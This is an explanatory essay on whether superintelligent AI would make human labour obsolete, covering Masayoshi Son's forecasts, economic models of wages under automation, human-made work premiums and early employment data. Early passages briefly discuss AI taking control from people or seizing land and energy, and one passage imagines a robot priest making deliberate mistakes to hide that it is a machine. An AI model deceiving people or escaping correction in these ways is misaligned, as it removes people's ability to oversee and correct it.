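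People can own property without being cleverer than whoever manages it. A baby can inherit a fortune managed by trustees, and a court can punish them if they steal it. Human ownership could survive a huge gap in intelligence in the same way, provided that the courts and police could still overrule the AI managing the property.

Legislators likewise depend on specialists who understand tax or medicine better than they do, and they keep control because they can dismiss those specialists and find others. If every available adviser, judge and inspector were an AI of the same design, people might go on passing laws without deciding much. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reports that Son has predicted 100 trillion AI agents by 2040, more than 10,000 for every person, and an end to the age in which humans are the highest form of life. People still write the laws that would determine whether so many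 agents could outvote humans or merely work for them.

The fact that people build AI will probably matter less over time. Asianet Newsable's *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner* reports that Son expects future models to design their successors because human engineers won't be intelligent enough. But unlike goldfish, which had no say in what humans would be like, people can try to choose the goals and restrictions of the first systems in the chain. That advantage lasts only if each generation of systems passes those goals on to the next.

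Son told South Korea's president not to worry, because people try to make their pets happy and ASI "does not eat protein". The way people treat fish is evidence against relying on this. People look after goldfish but catch more than a trillion wild fish a year, although herring are no less intelligent than goldfish. An AI that didn't want to eat people could still want their land or electricity, just as farmers clear orangutans' forests without wanting to eat the orangutans.

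Son's forecasts of how ASI will treat people have varied more than his belief in its superiority. In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) rejects the idea that ASI will replace humans and calls it a tool, a colleague and a partner. In October he warned that superintelligence could be "super dangerous" in the wrong hands, according to The Straits Times' *SoftBank’s Masayoshi Son has rare cautionary note on AI safety*. The same article puts SoftBank's investment in OpenAI at nearly $65 billion. The warning applies only if some person or government still controls the technology, and people would not have that control if they were to ASI as pets are to their owners.

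### What follows from the gap alone

| Possible consequence | Is a large gap enough? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins evenly matched contests of skill | Yes, if better play can change the result | Nothing |
| People can't anticipate its best ideas | Mostly | Whether it can explain them |
| AI makes scientific discoveries much faster | No | Experiments, equipment and data |
| AI defeats people who start with more resources | No | The size of their advantage, the time available and whether AI can find allies |
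| AI takes control from people | No | Its goals, its access and whether anyone can stop it |
| AI treats people well | No | Its goals, or those of whoever controls it |

The first two rows are close to what "far better than the best humans" means. The other rows need evidence that neither an intelligence test nor a better estimate than Son's could provide.

A large gap makes the AI's goals matter more. If a slightly superhuman AI has a bad goal, people have a fair chance of noticing and correcting it. If the gap is enormous and the AI also has money, machines and permission to act, its goal may determine the outcome, because nobody will be able to interfere. That outcome could be very good or very bad, and the gap makes either harder to reverse without making one more likely than the other.

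## Would human labour still earn a living wage?

The third step of the argument for human obsolescence is that human labour becomes worthless if AI is far enough ahead. Economists have long had a reason to doubt this. A person who is worse than a machine at every task can still do useful work, because the machine can't do everything at once. But that work may not pay enough to live on, which would make the person economically obsolete.

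### Reports and meal plans

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or 1,000 meal plans in an hour, and a person can write one report or 50 meal plans. The AI is 100 times as fast at reports and 20 times as fast at meal plans.

To write one meal plan, the AI gives up a tenth of a report, while the person gives up only a fiftieth. Because the person gives up less, they have a comparative advantage in meal plans. If the person spends an hour writing meal plans, the AI saves three minutes, enough to write five more reports. If the person spent that hour on a report instead, the AI would save only 36 seconds.

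So the person has work to do. But nobody will pay more for 50 meal plans than the AI would charge, and the AI can write all 50 in 0.05 hours.

| Price of an AI-hour | Most the person can earn in an hour |
|---|---|
| $2 | $0.10 |
| $145 | $7.25, the US federal minimum wage |
| $2,000 | $100 |

At $2 per AI-hour, a ten-hour day earns the person a dollar, a third of the World Bank's $3-a-day line for extreme poverty. The person's comparative advantage is the same in all three rows. The theory guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but not that the person will earn enough to live on. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the same objection, that we can't infer wages, the number of jobs or who gets the benefits from comparative advantage.

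The example also assumes that employing someone requires nothing beyond paying the wage. If the AI needs three minutes to check the person's 50 plans for mistakes, hiring the person saves no time, and the person couldn't get the job even by working for free. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to the economics writer Noah Smith, argues more generally that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that no longer hold under strong AI.

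### Smith's case for high wages

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) is the best-known defence of human wages. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but still thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs. He reasons that AI, unlike people, needs computing power, and that as long as computing power is scarce, its owners will reserve it for the most valuable work.

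In his example, a certain amount of computing power lets an AI doctor provide an appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

This depends on computing power staying expensive. If the clinic could rent more of it for $50, the AI appointment would be worth $950 after costs. The clinic would then prefer it to an appointment with a human doctor, which would be worth only $200 even if the doctor worked for free.

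Readers told Smith that computing would become far too cheap for his argument to work. Smith replied that abundant AI would make society richer, and a richer society would want more AI, which would keep up the value of its best uses. That is possible, but only if demand grows at least as fast as supply. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This is the price that matters for a job with a fixed standard, such as writing an adequate meal plan. If it kept falling at that rate, a wage ceiling of $100 an hour would drop below $8 after one year and to about 60 cents after two.

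The most capable AI is likely to stay scarce for longer than less capable AI. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on leading models, while the world has more than three billion workers. But the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models. Scarcity therefore protects workers more when only the best AI can do their jobs.

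Smith never claimed that high wages were guaranteed, and he worries that AI and people will compete for energy. If AI companies could turn any amount of energy into valuable work, they might bid up the price until people couldn't afford fuel or food. He thinks governments would probably prevent this, and that the rising cost of chip factories may limit AI before energy does. When he reposted the essay two years later, he added that readers could take it as an argument for some limit on the land and energy that data centres use.

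### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett thinks shared resources will eventually determine whether human labour earns a living wage. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch AI, 2025), he gives a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below the minimum needed to stay alive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in all tasks, including physical ones, so an ASI without capable robots wouldn't qualify.

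His argument starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

- **Y** is output and **A** is the level of technology.
- **L** is labour, **K** is capital such as factories and roads, and **W** is land or anything else that investment can't increase.
- **a**, **b** and **c** measure how much each input contributes. They add up to 1.

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. AGI that can replace any worker acts like an enormous increase in the supply of labour. Suppose a Cobb-Douglas production function has exponents of 0.6 on labour, 0.3 on capital and 0.1 on land. If labour grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 60 per cent, because ten times as many workers share the same factories and land. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage falls by only 21 per cent. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold,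 it falls by half.

Better technology can make up for this. In the last case, doubling A would return the wage to its old level, and a thousandfold larger workforce that included AI scientists might well double A. Barnett therefore expects technological progress to support wages for years after AGI arrives. But he doubts it can do so forever, because productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

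Wages have fallen to subsistence before. Until the Industrial Revolution, populations tended to grow until land was too scarce to feed more people. Starvation then set a lower limit on wages, because a shrinking workforce pushed them back up. If AI can do the work for less than it costs to feed a person, that limit disappears, because the supply of labour no longer shrinks when people can't afford to eat.

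Barnett acknowledges that his probabilities are guesses, and the equation gives no date. His mechanism is sound if machines can do all work and some essential resource stays fixed. He and Smith agree about comparative advantage but disagree about whether AI will first run short of something only it uses, such as chips, or something people also need.

### What happened to horses

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines could replace human workers as tractors had replaced farm horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about three million by 1960.

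Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but they lost their market because their work no longer covered the cost of keeping them. If a lorry could do a horse's daily work for $3, and the horse cost $4 a day to feed, stable and look after, its owner lost at least $1 a day by keeping it. Smith points out that food became cheaper over time, but city land for stables and people's time to care for the animals became too valuable to use on horses.

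The same can happen to any factor of production, even if it is still useful. People whose work is worth ten cents an hour would be in the horse's position if they had nothing else to live on.

People can retrain much more than horses could. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and then offices. Retraining supports wages only while there are tasks that machines can't do, or can't do cheaply.

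The other differences between people and horses matter more for survival than for wages. A horse's owner could stop breeding it or send it to slaughter. People have no owners, and they can vote, claim pensions and own the machines that replace them, so they might live comfortably even without earning a wage.

### When a few tasks keep wages high

If machines can do most tasks but not all, wages could rise enormously. Suppose a household spends $50 a day on manufactured goods and $50 on care for an elderly relative. Automation then cuts the cost of the goods to 50 cents. If the household buys the same things as before, care now takes up 99 per cent of its spending, and it has $49.50 a day left over. If it and other households spend that money on more care, carers' pay will rise.

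William Baumol observed in the 1960s that a string quartet still needed four players, yet musicians' pay had risen along with everyone else's. Economists call this the Baumol effect. For wages, what AI can do thus matters less than what is still scarce. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) accept that if AI leaves labour as a bottleneck for some important goods, workers could end up with a larger share of income than they have now, but they expect robots and computers to remove the bottleneck eventually.

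*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a model that can produce either outcome. It ranks tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so an economy can't easily make up for a shortage of one by doing more of another.

In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and the tasks are strong complements. With capital fixed, their equations give the results below. Output and the wage are both 1 when machines do nothing.

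| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Nearly 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise more than sixfold while machines take over the first four-fifths of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent from their peak. They reach their lowest point while people are still needed for one task in eleven. By then there are more than enough workers for the remaining tasks, so some must compete directly with machines, and their pay determines everyone else's.

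Investment can postpone the fall in wages. With 100 units of capital per unit of labour instead of ten, wages don't reach their lowest level until machines can do about 99 per cent of tasks. With unlimited capital, the wage would be about 133 if machines could do 98 per cent of tasks, but 1 if they could do all of them.

Long-run wages depend on whether there is a limit to the range of tasks humans can do. Korinek and Suh suggest that there might be, because a human brain has finite computing power. If so, AI eventually automates every task and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there are always enough harder tasks left for people, wages can rise forever. In a third scenario, AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks but leaves many that are much harder, so wages collapse and then recover once investment catches up.

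Wages depend less on the size of ASI's lead than on whether some essential tasks, including physical ones, remain beyond machines. An AI slightly better than the best humans at everything could lower wages more than one that was far better at 98 per cent of tasks and useless at the rest. Korinek and Suh's model simplifies a good deal by treating all workers as interchangeable, so a redundant accountant can take up any remaining task at once. When they let workers' skills differ, a shrinking group of "superstars" could earn ever more while automation devalued most people's labour.

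### The computing cost of replacing a worker

In the table, workers still earn something after full automation. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, explains what sets that amount. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, makes two assumptions: a finite amount of computing power can do any human's work, and the world's computing power keeps growing without limit. A worker is then worth the computing power that employing them saves:

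highest hourly wage = computing power needed to replace the worker × its hourly rental price

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Suppose a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for $2 an hour.

| Operations per second needed to replace the worker | Chips | Wage ceiling per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (a hundredth of the low brain estimate) | 0.1 | $0.20 |
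| 10¹⁶ (low brain estimate) | 10 | $20 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | $200 |
| 10¹⁸ (high brain estimate) | 1,000 | $2,000 |

A range from 20 cents to $2,000 is too wide to predict anyone's pay, but it does show which facts matter. An AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do a particular job, as a pocket calculator does for long division. For a job like plumbing, the ceiling on wages also has to include the cost of a robot and its energy.

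Cheaper computing lowers the ceiling, whatever it is today. If computing per dollar improves by 40 per cent a year, the $20 ceiling falls to about 70 cents in ten years, and the $2,000 ceiling to about $69. More efficient software lowers the ceiling further, since replacing each worker takes fewer chips.

An employer may still take a long time to reach the ceiling. In *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. The study estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. General-purpose AI may need less custom work than those vision systems did, so the delay could be shorter.

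Restrepo explains why comparative advantage wouldn't lead to a lasting split in which people do some essential tasks and AI does the rest. If AI's output keeps growing and people's doesn't, the human tasks soon hold back the whole economy. AI's owners then gain by using some of their computing power for those tasks as well. For the same reason, a very large country that trades with a very small one often makes both goods, and its costs determine their prices.

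People could still have some work to themselves. Restrepo calls work "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests that crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics might qualify. But this work can't pay more than the wage ceiling either, because employers would automate it if it did.

### Could workers still be better off?

A wage of 70 cents an hour would buy more than it does today if computing also made food, housing and medicine very cheap. In Restrepo's model, workers' total wages, measured by what they can buy, are at least as high after AGI as in an economy without it.

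In the proof's thought experiment, a group of workers moves to a zone without AI, where they live exactly as before and produce as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. That is impossible in a competitive market that already produces as much as it can, so their total wages can't be lower than what they produced before AGI.

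This holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs farmland, and AI companies have bid up its price, residents can't live as before. Restrepo admits this, but thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy too. He adds that even if it didn't, wages and income from land together would still rise, though workers who own no land might not benefit. Barnett worries about this case, so the two models differ mainly on whether anything besides computing power and skill stays scarce.

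Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo does. They point out that he compares against an economy with no automation, whereas workers today already benefit from a great deal of it. In Korinek and Suh's table, the final wage of 1.0 is no lower than the wage with no machines, so Restrepo's result holds, but workers who had earlier earned 6.6 would hardly feel better off.

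Total wages can also rise while some workers lose a large part of their income. In Restrepo's model, workers whose last protected task is automated can lose their extra pay suddenly if better software arrives while computing power is plentiful. If chips are the main constraint, employers automate more gradually and people have time to move to other work. A forecast of ASI is therefore little help in predicting how abruptly wages would change unless it includes how many chips will be available to run it.

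### Wages, labour's share and income

Wages can rise while labour's share of national income falls. Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of national income. If the economy then grows 100-fold while total wages double, their share falls to 1.2 per cent.

Restrepo expects the labour share to approach zero because human work adds a limited amount while computing power keeps growing. By his figures, this could take a while. He estimates that today's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second. At the low estimate of a brain's capacity, eight billion brains could perform 8 × 10²⁵, so computing power would have to grow about 80,000-fold, or double about 16 times, to match them. AI that needs fewer operations than a brain to do the same work would match human output sooner.

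Wages are only one part of household income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse under full automation but most people to become much richer, because people also have investments and other income. They wrote this for Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the benefits. Their prediction is still coherent, since many retired people already live well without wages.

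| | What happens to it | What people would live on |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's hopeful case | Wages rise, even if owners gain more | Mostly wages |
| Restrepo's model | Total wages hold up, labour share approaches zero | Wages, plus income from computing if they own some or governments share it |
| Barnett's pessimistic case | Wages fall below subsistence | Investments, welfare or charity |

### Who would own the machines?

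A person who needs $40,000 a year and earns 5 per cent on investments must own $800,000 to live without wages. If AI raised returns to 20 per cent, $200,000 would be enough, but many people don't have that much. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that by some counts 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022, even indirectly. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. Trammell and Patel doubt that automation would add much to the value of an ordinary house, since companies building data centres don't need a bungalow in Kansas City.

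Trammell and Patel's essay revisits the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because people who accumulated more machines needed workers to run them, which raised wages and lowered the return on each machine. Once robots can run other robots, this no longer limits inequality, and whoever owns and saves the most pulls further ahead. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies also stay private for years, so small investors can't easily buy shares in them.

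They expect poor countries to suffer too. For decades these countries have been able to catch up by importing equipment for their underused workers to operate. If machines can run without workers, a large workforce will no longer attract investment.

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks it is too extreme to predict that capital will take nearly all income. His *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) argues that capital's share could rise from 30 per cent to 60 or 70 and then stop. The share could approach 100 per cent while workers still earn something only if capital kept growing faster than labour forever, which would require investment in it to stay worthwhile. Fast progress makes that investment less worthwhile, because new chips make old ones obsolete. A chip that earns 30 per cent of its price each year is a good investment if it loses 20 per cent of its value a year,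 but a bad one if it loses 35 per cent.

Albrecht also says that labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. Korinek and Suh's model shows otherwise, since its workers still earn as much as the machines that can do their work. But he is right that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 per cent, though even a share of 70 per cent would be a serious problem for the many people who own no capital. *Dos Capital*, another reply to Trammell and Patel, argues that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. This dispute is an example, because one side describes the economy after the transition and the other describes the transition itself.

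### Living on transfers

Governments could give people an income that doesn't depend on work. If output per person grew tenfold, a tax that raised 10 per cent of it could pay everyone today's average income. If output only doubled, the same tax would pay a fifth of that, or roughly $18,000 a year in the United States.

Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income from it. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also favour a tax-funded basic income if all national income goes to capital. Trammell and Patel want a steep, progressive tax on capital, especially large inheritances.

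Economic Forces objects that such a tax would hurt workers if it came too early. While people and machines still complement each other, reducing investment would leave fewer machines per worker and lower pay. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, but think this is justified to limit inequality after full automation. The right policy may therefore change during the transition, and a government could easily misjudge when to introduce the tax.

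Capital can also move to countries with lower taxes. If investments return 100 per cent a year and owners put all the profits into such a country, it will have twice as much capital as the original country within a year, assuming the two started with equal amounts. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would need international agreement, and don't expect one to come easily.

Land and minerals can't move, so they are easier to tax. They earn only about 5 per cent of world income today, but if output per person rose tenfold, the same share would equal half of today's average income per person. If land and energy became scarce enough to push wages below subsistence, as Barnett fears, their share of income would rise, and so would the money available to support people. Whether governments would collect that money and pay it out depends partly on how much influence people keep once nobody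 needs their labour. A country with few data centres and little valuable land would have to rely on the generosity of others.

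## Which human work might last, and what do the data show so far?

People might keep some jobs even after machines can do them better. Some customers want a person to do the work, and the law may require one. Someone also has to say what people want. Machines may lack the bodies or local access that a job needs, though ASI with good robots would eventually have both. Preference and law could protect human work for as long as people choose, but it is harder to say how many people that work could employ.

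### Jobs for people because they are people

*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) uses the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that goes to humans only because they are human, even though machines could do it better and more cheaply. Its examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. Live musicians, nannies and potters might also qualify.

Such jobs can last only if customers can tell a person from a machine, keep preferring the person even if the machine has a better record, and have enough income to pay.

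Customers can most easily tell whether a human is doing the work when they are in the same room as the worker. A concertgoer can see the violinist, but someone who streams a recording has to trust the label. Even in person, customers may not always be able to tell. Korinek and Juelfs imagine a robot priest that deliberately makes small mistakes so that nobody suspects it is a robot.

Whether customers keep preferring human work probably depends on how much they lose by choosing it. A slightly crooked hand-thrown mug harms nobody, and people still watch human chess players whom a phone could beat. Choosing a human surgeon who loses more patients than a machine would is much harder to defend. Korinek and Juelfs make the same point about driving, since sufficiently advanced autonomous vehicles may kill far fewer people than human drivers do.

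They don't estimate how many nostalgic jobs there could be, but a simple calculation shows how much the number depends on customers' income. Suppose each job pays $40,000 and the worker receives everything the customers spend.

| Income per household | Share spent on human services | Jobs per 100 households |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 5% | About 4 |
| $100,000 | 10% | 25 |
| $300,000 | 20% | 150 |

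In the last row, nearly everyone who wanted a job could have one, while hardly anyone could in the first, where most households live on a modest basic income. The same total wealth also supports fewer of these jobs when a few people own most of it, because a family with 10,000 times the average income won't want 10,000 times as many piano lessons.

A shortage of nostalgic jobs would also lower the pay in those that remained. Korinek and Juelfs describe an economy that needs one worker to switch on the machines every morning. Human labour is still essential, but so many people compete for the job that the market wage falls below subsistence.

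### What buyers pay for a human maker

In the survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person than for an AI-generated equivalent, but they might not do so when spending their own money.

Experiments with labels are more informative. For *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) asked 149 people to rate 30 AI-made paintings, each randomly labelled as the work of a person or of AI. The human label raised ratings on all four scales.

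| Rating | Effect of the human label, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Liking | 0.17 |
| Beauty | 0.22 |
| Profundity | 0.47 |
| Worth | 0.61 |

Participants liked a painting only slightly more when they thought a person had made it, but they considered it worth a good deal more. This suggests they valued something about the maker as well as the picture, although they only had to estimate the painting's value, not buy it.

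*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured how much people would pay to play games designed by humans or by AI. Its three studies had 1,025 participants in total, some of whom designed simple computer games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. For comparison, a second AI model gave the same agent a single instruction, with no human help. Players then stated the most real money they would pay, up to a dollar, to play one of these games for at least a minute instead of the plain version it was based on. They paid only if a randomly drawn price was below their limit, so they had no reason to misstate that limit.

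In the first study, players offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. Games by 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, also earned less than the AI's. Across the studies, players who didn't know who had designed the games offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's, while those who did know offered 6.0 cents more. Players had noticed the labels showing who designed each game, since those in the last study remembered them correctly for 92.8 per cent of games.

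The human label therefore made almost no difference, though the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Based on the reported p-value of 0.79, we can't rule out that players would pay six or seven cents extra for a human designer, about the size of the AI's lead. AI also wrote the code for the human designers, so buyers who care about craft may have seen little human work worth paying for. Conlon and Schwardmann say it is less clear how far their results extend to superstar markets such as music or books. Fans often care about a singer's life, but nobody in the experiment knew anything about the designers.

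### When nobody can tell the difference

Players who saw no labels could not tell whether a person or the AI had designed a game. On average, they put the chance that it was a person at 59 per cent for the AI's games and 58 per cent for people's.

*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) suggests that when people can't easily tell human work from AI work, they are more likely to think the work they like is human. The data came from a test on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which 11,123 people judged whether a person or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median respondent got 60 per cent right, when guessing would give 50. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if they had chosen it as their favourite, after allowing for differences between people and between pictures. The effect was about the same whether a person or AI had made the picture.

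Of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent still chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, and 80 per cent of those who did believed a person had made it.

The readers of one blog are not typical art buyers. They also named their favourites after judging all the pictures, so some may have picked from those they had already called human. That order of questions can't explain a similar result in an earlier poetry experiment, which Chen and colleagues reanalysed, because the 230 participants rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say a human had written it.

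Buyers can thus go on preferring human makers without paying them, because the preference depends on who buyers believe made the work. If people take their own enjoyment as a sign that a human was involved, they will mistake AI work for human work more often as AI gets better at pleasing them. Human artists would then need proof of origin that buyers trust, or they would have to work in front of an audience. If an ASI could forge the proof, working in front of an audience would be the only option left.

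### Work that law or ethics reserves for people

*What will remain for people to do*, an essay on the website of Columbia University's Knight Institute, argues that some paid work could remain even if AI did every economically useful task more productively than people. One reason it gives is "moral limits", meaning that some tasks call for moral judgement, which people may believe only a human should exercise. Sentencing a criminal is a likely example.

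These limits apply even if machines do the work better. Voters choose a legislator partly to have someone who answers to them, and a machine that drafted better laws wouldn't meet that need. A rule that judges must be human could therefore outlast the arrival of ASI by centuries.

Work reserved for humans could also disappear within a few years if people changed their minds. Korinek and Juelfs suggest that well-calibrated artificial judges might be more accurate and more humane than human ones, without the inconsistency and discrimination of today's courts. An innocent defendant might well prefer an artificial judge. If artificial judges were more accurate, reserving the job for humans would mean more wrongful convictions, and support for the rule could fade as the gap in accuracy grew.

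Liability is a weaker protection for jobs. A hospital may need a doctor to sign for each treatment so that someone is responsible if it goes wrong. But one doctor could sign thousands of AI decisions a day, and if the AI were far more capable than the doctor, the signature would be little evidence that the treatment was right. To protect many jobs, a law would have to require a minimum number of staff, as nurseries must have enough staff for the number of children.

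Few people hold the offices that voters are most likely to reserve for humans. The United States has roughly half a million elected posts, many of them part-time, and a labour force of about 170 million. Even if all the posts were full-time, they would employ about 0.3 per cent of the labour force.

### Bodies and wishes

Physical work is the largest area in which today's AI is barely used. IO+'s *AI’s real labor impact* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a study, could observe no use of AI in the jobs of 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and mechanics.

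ASI alone wouldn't replace manual workers overnight, because somebody has to build the robots. If factories made a million capable robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about a billion after ten years. If output doubled only every two years, that would take more than 17 years. A robot that works day and night could replace several people, which would shorten the wait. Cooks and mechanics may therefore keep their jobs years longer than programmers, but not permanently, and former programmers may compete for those jobs in the meantime.

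Saying what people want is different, because it stays necessary however intelligent AI becomes. An ASI might predict what someone will order for dinner, but the choice still belongs to the diner. Customers aren't paid to choose, though. Designers, editors and product managers are paid to guess what other people will like, and the computer-game experiment is a bad sign for them. Before seeing the AI's ideas, both amateurs and professionals wrongly expected their own games to earn more than the AI's, by nine cents and 17 cents respectively.

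Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the AI did better partly because it could easily produce more ideas. Its single instruction averaged 235 words, while the professionals wrote 89 words per game across all their messages. The professionals might have done better with weeks to work instead of minutes, but the AI could then also have tested and improved its game, which the experiment didn't allow.

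### Young workers in exposed jobs

Current AI might already be changing who gets hired. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million American workers using records from the payroll company ADP, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, a measure of how far language models could take over their tasks.

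They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

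The gap was 15 per cent a year before. Earlier versions of the study reported 13 and 16 per cent, but those figures came from a different calculation, so comparing them with the 19 per cent figure exaggerates how fast the gap has grown.

Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer widens it without ever being out of work, because less exposed jobs have one more worker and more exposed jobs have one fewer. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

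Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their findings descriptive. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. More and less exposed jobs had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.

Evidence from France is similar. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France article of 8 October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

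The South Korean figures look more dramatic. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*, the Bank of Korea found that employment of people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 94 per cent of the losses were in industries highly exposed to AI. South Korea's shrinking young population accounts for part of the total, but it can't easily explain why the losses are so concentrated, or why workers in their 50s gained 173,000 jobs in the same industries.

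### Remote work as a rival explanation

The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly jobs that people can do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that many studies have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. Inexperienced employees learn more slowly away from colleagues and are harder to supervise, so a company that has switched to remote work may prefer to hire experienced people.

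Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In separate analyses, a two-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

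The timing also favours remote work as a cause of the early decline, which began before ChatGPT could have affected hiring. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that juniors' share of new hires in the four countries was already about five points below its 2019 level on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Harvard economist David Deming makes the same argument in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), dating the start of the decline to about six months before the release.

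Remote work is a less convincing explanation for what has happened since. The move out of the office was largely over by 2022, yet the gap in the payroll records was still widening in mid-2026, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say it persists when they allow for remote work. Lambert and Schindler, whose data stop in 2025, don't rule out strong effects of AI. The two measures of exposure have a rank correlation of 0.77, so separating them is difficult even with hundreds of millions of records. Both causes may well have contributed, with remote work more important at first and AI later.

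The newest American data show no unemployment crisis among recent graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. They chose June, July and August 2026 because unemployment among graduates is highest in summer, when a new class starts looking for work. The rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader measure showed no significant increase either.

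This is consistent with the payroll study. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed in the survey but is missing from the software industry's payroll. A household survey also covers far fewer young graduates than payroll records do, so it could miss a moderate change. Together, the two studies suggest that some young people are entering different occupations than they would have chosen a few years ago, but that not many more of them are unemployed.

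### What the data can say about ASI

These figures all describe AI that mostly helps people do their jobs and that employers have been slow to adopt. In the Anthropic study, language models could in theory handle 94 per cent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but use covered only 33 per cent. A small effect on employment today could therefore mean that AI creates as much work as it removes, or that most of the change hasn't happened yet.

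Even healthy employment under widespread automation would be weak evidence of how workers would fare under ASI. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for a long time before they collapse, so data collected during the rise would show workers better off than ever.

A large effect wouldn't show whether ASI will make humans obsolete either. If AI took over every routine task that companies give to beginners and then stopped improving, young people would struggle to find a first job, but experienced workers would remain essential. They would also become scarcer as companies trained fewer replacements. The gap for 22-to-25-year-olds could grow well beyond 19 per cent even if ASI never arrived.

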